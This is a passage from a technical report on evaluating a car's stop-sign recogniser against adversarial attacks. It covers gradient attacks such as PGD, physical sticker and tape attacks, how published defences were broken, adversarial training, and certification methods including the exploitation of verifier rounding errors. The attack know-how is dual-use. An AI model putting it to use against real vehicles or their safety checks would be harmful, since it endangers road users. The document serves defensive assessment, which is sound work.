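Another of their rules can save work. One attack path *dominates* another if it causes at least the same damage and is no harder on any of the five factors. A vandal who can put stickers on a stop sign could also unbolt it. That takes minutes, a spanner and no knowledge of neural networks, and it leaves both the driver and the camera without a sign. On these factors, removal dominates the sticker attack, and the carmaker cannot prevent it, so there is little reason to spend money on sticker tests alone. However, none of the five factors covers how long an attack goes unnoticed. The road authority will soon replace a missing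 sign, whereas a few odd stickers might stay up for months. The argument also fails for a backdoor, since removing one sign does not affect the rest of the fleet.

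## Attacking the component and measuring the damage

A team that rates the sticker attack without testing it can defend any score from 14 to 27. It can settle much of the argument by attacking the recogniser. A specialist might find a working pattern in an afternoon. A month's work might instead produce nothing that fools the camera from more than two metres away, in which case the weakness is much smaller than it looked in the risk table.

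Attack tests matter even more when the supplier has already added a defence. Researchers have published dozens of defences that stopped every attack their designers tried but failed once somebody studied how the defences worked. Without test results, a risk analyst would probably have assumed that each one made attacks harder.

Ordinary testing seldom finds rare failures. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker would search for that failure, so an assessor has to search for it too.

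### How small changes add up

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to lower the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the output is for a given input. An attacker who makes an adversarial input leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to raise the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat this as an optimisation problem:

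find the change δ in S that maximises L(θ, x + δ, y)

Here x is the original image, y the correct answer, θ the model's parameters, L the loss and S the set of changes the attacker may make. Most often, the attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε, which researchers call an ℓ∞ limit. An ℓ2 limit instead restricts the overall size of the change, and an ℓ0 limit restricts how many pixel values may change.

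A very simple recogniser shows why tiny changes can be enough. Suppose it takes 10,000 brightness values between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and adds the results to get a score. The attacker may change each value by at most 0.01, which is about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image and too little for anyone to notice. To lower the score, the attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so all 10,000 together lower it by 1. If the recogniser converts its score to a confidence with the standard logistic formula, this can lower the confidence from 0.90 to 0.77, which is below the threshold of 0.8.

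Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) show in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that an attacker who changes each input to a linear model by at most ε can shift its score by up to ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. A camera with four times as many pixels would let the attacker shift the score four times as far without changing any pixel more than before, if the weights stayed the same size.

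Random noise of the same strength typically moves the score by only about 0.01, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves, because each pixel is brightened or darkened at random and most of the effects cancel. For the same reason, adding random noise to the training images does little to protect a network. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a one-step attack on handwritten digits fooled an ordinary network 89.4% of the time. Training with random noise left that rate between 86% and 91%, while training on attacked images cut it to 17.9%.

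Real networks have many layers and are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same explanation to hold. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption by following the straight line from an image to its attacked version. The line crossed many regions in which the network follows different linear rules, which contradicts the assumption. The attacks still work, so the example is useful for understanding how small changes accumulate but less reliable for explaining why deep networks are vulnerable.

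### One step or many

For a deep network, the attacker needs to know which way to push each pixel. The *gradient* of the loss gives the answer. It contains one number per input, which says how fast the loss would rise if that input rose. The one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient once and moves every input by the full limit in the direction that raises the loss:

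x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient is accurate only close to the original image, so one large step may overshoot. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves any pixel that a step has taken past the limit back to the limit. The attack usually starts from a random point within the limit, and a careful tester repeats it from several such points.

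The choice of attack greatly affects the result. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, to resist attacks. They then attacked it by changing each pixel value by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 87.3% |
| Seven steps, prepared on an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |
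| Seven steps, prepared on a second network trained to resist attacks | 64.2% |
| One step, with full knowledge | 56.1% |
| Seven steps, with full knowledge | 50.0% |
| Twenty steps, with full knowledge | 45.8% |

A supplier could truthfully quote any of these figures as its model's accuracy under attack. The carmaker should therefore refuse a figure that comes without a description of the attack.

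### Attackers who lack the model file

Only someone with the parameters can compute the gradient directly. Black-box attackers must estimate a useful direction from the model's answers. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish *score-based* attacks, in which the attacker sees the confidence score, from *decision-based* attacks, in which the attacker sees only the final answer. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A car owner who hears only the warning sound would have to use a decision-based attack. Showing the camera 1,000 pictures for ten seconds each would take less than three hours, but the camera would blur the fine differences between pictures that such attacks depend on. The attacker could instead use a surrogate model, which, based on the table, appears to work much better if its training resembled the target's.

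In a physical attack, the attacker changes an object and cannot set pixel values directly. Distance, angle, light and the camera all affect how the change appears in the image. The change may be large and visible, as long as people don't recognise it as an attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed spectacle frames that let the wearer avoid recognition or pass for somebody else, and black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs. Object detectors are harder to fool than classifiers because they examine many candidate areas of different sizes, and the attacker has to succeed in all of them. Researchers have done this with an attack called ShapeShifter. The stop-sign recogniser is a detector, so the carmaker should not assume that results for classifiers apply to it.

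### A test protocol

Carlini and colleagues provide a checklist for attack tests but warn against following it mindlessly, because a completely ineffective defence could pass every item. A team testing the recogniser might proceed as follows.

An evaluation begins with a threat model precise enough for a test to disprove the supplier's claim. For example, the supplier might claim that an attacker who has the model file and is allowed to cover a tenth of the sign cannot prevent the warning during a daytime approach. "The recogniser is robust" is too vague to test. The team should assume that the attacker knows how any defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a new random number for each image, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the model.

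The team next sets the limit on changes, and tests the attack at that limit and at a range of others. It then plots the attack's success rate against the size of the change, so the carmaker can see whether the recogniser fails just beyond the agreed limit or has a comfortable margin.

The tester should then run several kinds of attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend a many-step gradient attack, at least one attack that uses no gradients, one that uses only the model's decisions, and one prepared on a similar model. Running two nearly identical gradient attacks adds little. The tester also should not rely on the attack that the supplier used in training, because the model may have adjusted to that particular attack.

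The most important test is an adaptive attack, which the tester begins by asking why the defence should work. For example, if the supplier smooths each image before passing it to the network, the attack should target the smoothing and the network together. This takes skill and time, and a team with a fixed budget may be tempted to run only standard tools.

A failed attack may mean only that the tester made a mistake. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists several warning signs, and Carlini and colleagues add the last one in this table.

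| Warning sign | Why the attack is suspect |
|---|---|
| One step succeeds more often than many steps | The longer search should do at least as well and has probably got stuck |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | Extra knowledge should not make an attacker weaker |
| Random noise finds errors that the gradient attack misses | The gradient is pointing in a useless direction |
| A larger limit brings no more successes | Every change allowed before is still allowed |
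| With no limit, some attacks still fail | The attacker could replace the whole image |
| Doubling the number of steps brings more successes | The search stopped too early |

Mądry and colleagues found a paper that reported 70% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. That accuracy cannot be right, because changes of up to 0.5 per pixel are enough to turn any picture a uniform grey.

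### Counting successes

The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts that achieve their stated goal. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly when each is attacked within a stated limit. The report should give both, along with ordinary accuracy and, if a defence works by rejecting suspicious images, the number of harmless images the model rejects.

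When the team uses several attacks, robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under all of them. Suppose one attack fools the model on 40 of 100 signs, and another fools it on 30, including 20 that the first did not. The first attack alone would suggest a robust accuracy of 60%, but a real attacker can choose whichever attack works on a given sign, so the correct figure is 40%.

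The team must also decide what counts as an attempt. The car warns the driver after five good images in a row, and a four-second approach produces 120 images. If a sticker spoiled half of the images, independently and at random, the recogniser would still get five good images in a row on about 87% of approaches. The attack success rate would be 50% per image but only 13% per approach. This calculation is unreliable because real consecutive images are very similar, which is a good reason to test whole approaches.

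Tests on a real sign are slow, so teams tend to run few of them. If a sticker works on six approaches out of ten, the usual 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 26% to 88%. If it fails every time, the team can still calculate an upper bound on the rate. An attack with success rate p fails in all of 300 independent trials with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. After 300 straight failures, the team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures with no successes.

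The trials have to be independent, however. Three hundred images from ten approaches are closer to ten trials than to 300, and ten failed attacks only show that the attack's success rate is below about 26%. The bound also applies only to that attack under those conditions. It doesn't cover a different sticker, or the same sticker after another week of improvement. No number of failed attacks can show that a successful one doesn't exist, and this is the main reason to use certificates.

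### How published defences failed

The field's history is the best argument for adaptive attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs in 2017. A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading conference, whose developers claimed they resisted white-box attacks but had not proved it.

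Seven of the nine defences depended on what Athalye and colleagues call *obfuscated gradients*. Adversarial inputs still exist under such a defence, but the gradient is useless for finding them. A designer can cause this, sometimes by accident, by using an operation that has no usable gradient, random changes to the input, or a calculation so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Athalye and colleagues found a way round each. When an operation had no usable gradient, for instance, they ran it as normal but used a smooth approximation to work out the direction of the next step. They completely defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the other. Under attack, four of the seven had an accuracy of 0%, and the rest had 5%, 9% and 55%. The method of Mądry and colleagues, which does not obfuscate gradients, had 47%.

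By 2020 nearly all designers of defences tested them with adaptive attacks, whereas almost none had done so in 2017. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen of the recent defences they selected. Many of the designers had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. The designers of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

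Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined, but that result can't be used to estimate how often defences fail, because they picked the defences to illustrate different ideas rather than at random. They did report every defence they had picked, including some that turned out to fail in similar ways. They also concluded that no single attack would have broken all thirteen and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. That judgement predates AI agents that can write and test code by themselves.

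A month later, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, automated as much of the testing as they could. Mądry and colleagues had run PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images, reached much the same loss every time, and conjectured that no other gradient attack would do much better. Croce and Hein found two weaknesses in PGD. Its step size is fixed, so the search may stall. The usual loss also fails on a very confident model, because the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. In one case, dividing the model's scores by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, made the measurement of its robustness much more accurate.

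Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines two improved versions of PGD with another white-box attack and a black-box one, and has no settings for the tester to adjust. One improvement to PGD is that it halves the step size when progress slows and restarts from the best point so far. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was more than 10 percentage points lower. They recommend it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack.

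RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack. Its maintainers also ask for adaptive attacks, so that designers don't simply learn to beat AutoAttack, and they rank models by the best known robust accuracy, which takes those attacks into account. For example, MeanSparse, an addition to somebody else's trained model, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack and seemed to improve on the original, but an adaptive attack cut its score to 73.10%, below the original's.

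### The best results and what they cost

*Adversarial training* is the main defence that has held up against attacks. At each step of training, the developer attacks the current model, then adjusts its parameters to give the right answers on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as a nested optimisation problem, which is to find the parameters θ that minimise the average of the largest loss an attacker can cause on each image. With a seven-step attack, each adjustment takes about eight gradient calculations instead of one.

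The highest confirmed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 73.71%, from a large network also trained on 300 million synthetic images. The result dates from 2024, but *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) notes that the leaderboard's most recent model is from 2024, so newer work may be missing. Bunzel compared RobustBench's 186 models with ordinary ones. The last column below gives the average loss of ordinary accuracy where a figure was available for exactly the same architecture.

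| Test set | Limit on each value (0–255) | Ordinary accuracy of top model | Robust accuracy of top model | Average cost in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 points |

The ImageNet figure, which is for a different MeanSparse model, is probably too high because it comes from AutoAttack alone. Adaptive attacks lowered MeanSparse's score by more than two points on both of the other test sets. For comparison, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports 55.53% on ImageNet at the same limit, with 76.86% accuracy on unattacked images.

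These results are much better than the 45.8% of 2017, but an attacker can still fool the best CIFAR-10 model on more than a quarter of the pictures with changes that a person would hardly see. More data and larger networks should help up to a point. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites a prediction that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, partly because people also misclassify some of the attacked images. The computation needed for training is another obstacle. A fast method in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reached 50.45% on CIFAR-10 with a small network, and the only method that did better in that paper's comparison takes several times as much computation to train.

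The loss of ordinary accuracy may matter more to a carmaker. The top hardened CIFAR-10 model gets 6.3% of unaltered pictures wrong, while the best ordinary model gets 0.5% wrong. Differences in architecture explain only part of that gap. Suppose that a carmaker's fleet passes a million stop signs a day and that a hardened recogniser misses one more sign in every thousand. The fleet would miss 1,000 more signs a day to protect against an attack that may never happen. Carlini and colleagues accept this argument where attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack are not very harmful. The second condition fails at a fast crossroads, so the carmaker has a dilemma. A reliable map of stop signs might be a better choice, because it helps against both stickers and mud.

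The protection from adversarial training also doesn't carry over from one kind of attack to another, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*. *Auto-ART* (2026), which automates robustness tests, tested ten RobustBench models with ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits on the attack's changes to the input, and reports that this exposes failures that testing with only one kind of limit would miss. A model trained to resist small changes to every pixel may offer little resistance to large changes to a few pixels, such as those made by a sticker.

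### An industrial procedure

Companies need a procedure that engineers can follow without being specialists in adversarial attacks. Confiance.ai, a French research programme with industrial partners, has developed one, which Awadid and Robert describe in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*. It requires the company to state in advance how far the model's behaviour may deviate under a disturbance of a given strength. For the recogniser, the company might require that the share of signs it detects fall by no more than two percentage points when images are 30% darker.

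The engineer gathers the inputs, chooses a suitable tool, applies the disturbance (here, darkening) to the test images, and compares the results with those for the undisturbed images. In this example, the requirement allows detection to fall by at most two points. If it falls by 1.5 points, the model meets the requirement. If it falls by three, the engineer can reduce the darkening until the loss is within two points, and so find the range of darkening in which the model meets the requirement. If it falls by 20, the engineer reports the failure and stops.

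The tools include noise that imitates particular faults, such as blur from a vibrating camera or missing lines from a damaged sensor, and standard attacks such as PGD. Partners have used the procedure on weld inspection, demand forecasting and industrial visual inspection. Awadid and Robert say this work was highly valuable and led to better tools, but the results are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the procedure found weaknesses that other tests had missed.

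Setting the limit before the test is good practice because it stops a team from choosing a limit that the model happens to meet. However, the procedure does not define the boundary between "slightly" and "significantly" over the limit. If a team lowers the disturbance until the model passes, a careless report might include only the pass, so reports should always include the result at the original level. The procedure also has no step for designing an adaptive attack, so a supplier whose defence obfuscates gradients could pass the PGD test and still have a vulnerable model.

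### Do attackers make small pixel changes?

Most of the research above concerns faint changes to every pixel of a digital image. Critics object that real attackers have easier methods, and the available evidence largely supports them. In a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, described by Vassilev and colleagues, researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes, or pictures and videos of other people.

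The phishing study covered only examples the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed an optimised attack that made the detector confidently wrong. But nothing in either case suggests that attackers needed such an elaborate attack.

Carlini and colleagues concede that limits on pixel changes don't match real threats well, and that attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars. They defend the limits because they are exact, which lets researchers compare results, and because a model that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. The second reason is plausible if the attacker can alter the digital image, but less convincing for a vandal, whose pattern has to survive printing, distance and rain. Resisting small changes also does not show that a model will resist realistic ones, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge. According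 to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, state-of-the-art models remain vulnerable to changes as natural as shifting or rotating the picture.

The carmaker can use pixel attacks to compare two versions of the recogniser with little effort and to check whether a defence has any effect. To rate the risk on the road, it needs tests with things that people would really put on a sign. A tester with no training might cover part of a sign with ordinary tape and find within a day that the warning no longer sounds. This attack would score 0 for time, expertise, knowledge and equipment, and 4 for access to the sign. A total of 4 means high feasibility, which combined with a severe impact gives a risk value of 5, regardless of the recogniser's robust accuracy.

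## Proving limits on what an attacker can do

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Failed attacks cannot establish this, because a different attack might still succeed, and how many attacks are tried depends on the tester's skill and patience.

A TARA team could also use a certificate to settle some arguments over attack feasibility. The team could rule out every attack within the certified limit instead of guessing how many weeks an expert would need to develop one.

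### Bounding a network's output

Many proof methods rely on the simple structure of common networks. Each unit, or neuron, adds up its weighted inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 if it isn't. The graph of this rule, called the rectified linear unit (ReLU), consists of two straight pieces. A network of such neurons therefore computes a function that is also made of linear pieces, though there may be an enormous number of them.

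Suppose a toy recogniser has only two neurons and one input, the brightness x of the sign on a scale from 0 to 1. The first neuron responds when the sign is too bright and the second when it is too dark:

a = max(0, x − 0.4)

b = max(0, 0.6 − x)

score = 0.5 − a − b

Interval bound propagation passes a range of values through a network one layer at a time to bound its output. Suppose a stop-sign recogniser computes two intermediate values, a and b, from a photograph's brightness, and reports a stop sign if the score 0.5 − a − b is positive. A photograph with a brightness of 0.5 scores 0.3. If an attacker can change the brightness by up to 0.1, it lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a and b each lie between 0 and 0.2. The score is therefore at least 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.1, which proves that the attacker cannot hide the sign with such a change.

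If the attacker can change the brightness by 0.2, a and b can each reach 0.3, and the lower bound drops to −0.1. The method fails to give a certificate, although no attack exists, because it assumes that both neurons can reach 0.3 at once. In fact, a reaches 0.3 only when x is 0.7, and b only when x is 0.3.

An exact method considers every combination of neurons that are on (giving a positive output) or off:

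| Neurons that are on | Brightness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 |
| First only | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Second only | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Neither | Impossible | None |

The score never falls below 0.2, so the sign is safe from this attacker. Within each row, all the formulas are linear, so standard constraint solvers handle them well. But the number of rows doubles with each added neuron, so two neurons give four rows and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

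A compromise, known as branch and bound, is to split the problem only where the bounds are too loose. In the example, one split is enough. If x lies between 0.3 and 0.5, a is at most 0.1 and b at most 0.3, so the score is at least 0.1. The other half gives the same result by symmetry. The best current tools combine branch and bound with tighter bounds, which use straight lines to track how each neuron depends on the input.

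### Aircraft collision avoidance

Much of the early work on verifying neural networks concerned ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses inputs such as another aircraft's distance, direction and speed to advise a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict". The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available in certified aircraft hardware. Developers therefore tried replacing the table with 45 small networks that needed less than three megabytes in total. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice in a situation between two simulated ones.

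In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to close those gaps. Each network had five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons, far too many to check every combination of active and inactive neurons. Their algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear constraints. It searches for an input that violates the desired property, temporarily letting neurons break the ReLU rule. It corrects these errors one by one, and considers a neuron's active and inactive cases separately only if repeated corrections fail. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons in this way was often enough. If the search ends in a contradiction, no violating input exists and the property is proved.

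Researchers used a verification algorithm to prove, for instance, that none of 42 neural networks would advise "clear of conflict" in specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Another property took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and the algorithm ran out of time on four more. It also found that one network, after advising a weak left turn, could give incorrect advice that contradicted the original table. Signs of this discrepancy had already appeared in simulations, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

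### What verifiers can handle now

In the July 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers wrote it in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

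The table gives the winner's results on five sets of problems.

| Network | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small version of the YOLO object detector | Not comparable | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
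| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters is evidently a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems let the attacker change only a single pixel. The traffic-sign networks are much smaller, and no tool proved anything about them. In at least 36 of the 45 traffic-sign problems, the networks really were vulnerable, so a better verifier would not have helped.

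The YOLO result is the most relevant to the recogniser because the recogniser is also a detector. The property required the detector to still find the object, with enough confidence, after any small change to the image. But the images were only 52 by 52 pixels, and the designers had replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one.

To compare proofs with the attack tests, researchers use *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which they can prove that no attack within the limit changes the answer. Ladner and colleagues include figures for networks trained to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 per pixel value on the 0–255 scale, one such network had an ordinary accuracy of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.5%. The certified figure is less than half the robust accuracy of the best adversarially trained network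 at the same limit. A supplier who wanted the proof would have to accept a network that misclassifies more than four in ten unaltered images, which is hard to defend for a car. With changes of up to 2, ordinary accuracy is 83.5% and certified accuracy is 66.0%.

### Certifying by adding noise

Randomised smoothing avoids the need to look inside the network. The computer makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel value of each copy, and runs all the copies through the network. The smoothed model's output is the label that comes up most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change to the original image smaller than the following radius can alter this output:

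R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_B is the probability that it gives the second most common. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes about 2.33. If p_A is at least 0.99, p_B is at most 0.01, which becomes about −2.33. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

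The proof works because an attacker who changes the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The old and new clouds overlap, so the network's answers cannot all change. In the worst case, the probability of the top label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). A change of size 1 could cut it from 0.99 to 0.63, but the label would still be the most likely. A change of size 1.16 could cut it to 0.5, where the guarantee ends. Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

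A radius of 1.16 covers only small changes to an image. It is an ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. Turning a single colour pixel from black to white changes its red, green and blue values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or about 1.73, so the certificate does not cover it. The certificate does cover faint changes, such as 1,000 pixel values that each change by nine steps out of 255.

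A white sticker over a black area of 10 by 10 pixels changes the image by √300, or about 17.3. More noise allows a larger radius, but with 100,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, the largest radius anyone can certify is about 4σ, even if every copy gets the same label. To certify against the sticker, σ would have to exceed 4, which would completely obscure the sign because the entire range from black to white is 1.

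Noise also makes the network less accurate. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at a radius of 1 and 12% at a radius of 3. Ordinary accuracy fell from 67% for the model used at radius 0.5 to 44% for the one used at radius 3. Later methods clean up the noisy copies before classification using diffusion models, which are image generators that have learned to remove noise. According to *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), this approach has produced state-of-the-art results.

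Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on 2019 hardware, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for 50,000 images at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. A carmaker could run this certification in the laboratory but not in a car that receives thirty images a second. Even without a certificate, a prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, during which the camera would record four more images. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the smoothed result directly and calibrates its answers once. Such calibration normally assumes that later images resemble the calibration images, and an attacker has a strong incentive to violate that assumption.

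Smoothing certificates also carry a small risk of error, because their probabilities are estimated from a sample. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even an error rate below 0.1% makes them unsuitable for security-critical uses. That seems too strict for a recogniser whose ordinary errors are far more common. *LipNeXt* instead uses a network with a built-in limit on how fast its output can change as the input changes. This limit gives a certificate without sampling, and the method works for models with billions of parameters.

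### Certificates against patches

A sticker makes a large change to a small area, so it needs a different limit. A patch certificate covers an attacker who can replace a region of a given size, anywhere in the image, with any content.

One way to get such a certificate is to cover part of the image with a blank mask and classify what remains. The assessor repeats this with the mask in many positions, so that wherever a patch of the agreed size is placed, at least one mask hides it completely. Suppose the network recognises the stop sign in every masked copy of a clean photograph. If an attacker then adds a patch, at least one masked copy hides it completely and is unchanged, so the network still recognises the stop sign there. If the patch changes the network's answer for the full image, the two answers differ and the system can raise an alarm.

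A more ambitious method gives the right label despite the patch. It classifies overlapping vertical strips of the image separately, counts each strip's label as one vote, and picks the label with the most votes. An image 224 pixels wide has 224 strips if one starts at every column and strips wrap round at the edge. If each strip is 19 pixels wide, a patch 32 pixels wide can touch 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of them. In the worst case, all 50 switch from the right label to the runner-up, which cuts the right label's lead by 100 votes. The right label is therefore safe if it leads by more than 100 votes without the patch.

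The best recent figures are for alarms. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports certified accuracies of 70.1% and 73.6% on ImageNet, depending on the network, for a patch that covers 2% of the image. Earlier methods in the same comparison reached 45.5% to 64.9%. These figures are much higher than those for small pixel changes, but the guarantee is weaker because it covers only a warning. The carmaker would have to decide how the car responds. Braking at every alarm would be dangerous, but a message to the driver might be enough.

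The size of the patch also matters. If a stop sign 75 centimetres wide fills the image, a 2% patch is a square about 11 centimetres wide. A larger sticker is outside the limit, and so, usually, are two stickers in different places. *MRCert* (2026) notes that some variants of an existing defence cannot handle two patches. It also addresses a practical gap in that a car in use may have only the patched image and no clean one to start from.

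*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) tests patch certificates on datasets that include a German set with 43 kinds of traffic sign. The method certifies that the right label stays among the model's top few guesses. This is of limited use here, because a car that acts on the model's first guess will not brake if "stop" is ranked third.

### Attacks outside the proved limit

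Critics of certificates say that the proofs are correct but cover the wrong attacks. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that limits on pixel changes are unlikely to cover a simple rotation or shift of the image. They worry that customers will hear the word "guarantee" and drop their other security measures. Hardly any of the certificates described above would cover the tape attack on the recogniser, for example. These certificates also don't cover the backdoor, because adding the yellow square is a large change to the image. Certificates against poisoning are a separate technique.

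Cullen and colleagues also stress that a certificate does not show that the label is right. If tape has already made the network read a stop sign as a speed limit, the car's computer might correctly certify that no small further change would alter that reading. This objection is convincing for certificates that a car computes on the road, but it is weaker in the laboratory, where the assessor knows the right label and counts only correct answers. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search, so a supplier should keep them confidential.

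Proofs don't have to rely on limits on how much pixels change. An assessor can describe a realistic change with a few numbers, such as the camera's angle, and prove that the label stays the same for every value in a range. Ladner and colleagues include two examples. In one, a robot's camera moves slightly, and the winning tool proved 93 of 100 cases. In the other, a generative network slants handwritten digits, and several tools solved all 72 cases, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for the other eight.

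These results show that the idea works, but it is not yet ready for use on the road. The camera moved by only about 0.01 mm or turned by only 0.00025 degrees. A proof that relies on a generative network covers only the images that the network can produce, and real rain or glare may look different. An overall change in brightness would be a sensible place to start for the recogniser, because a single number describes it.

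### Arithmetic in the proof and in the car

Proofs usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. A common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits. In this format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, because it cannot store 100,000,001. If it subtracts 100,000,000 before adding 1, it gets 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers therefore prove facts about an ideal model rather than the program that runs on the device.

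Katz and colleagues had acknowledged that floating-point error prevented their tool from guaranteeing correct results. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed how an attacker could exploit such errors. They found inputs that fooled an ordinary trained network where a verifier had certified it as robust. They also constructed networks for which another kind of verifier gave wrong answers. The second result matters more to a carmaker that buys its model, since a dishonest supplier could deliver a network that passes verification and still misbehaves.

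Rounding errors are probably a small problem for an honestly trained network, because they are tiny and matter only when the score is extremely close to the threshold. The carmaker could ask for a proof that includes a margin, such as one showing that the score stays above 0.81 when the threshold is 0.8. A margin would not stop someone who designs a network to magnify rounding errors.

The verifiers can also be wrong. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. Errors can go unnoticed. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while the winner proved 123. This may be a real advance, but the problems' designers had removed nearly all cases with known counterexamples, so the set could hardly expose a false proof.

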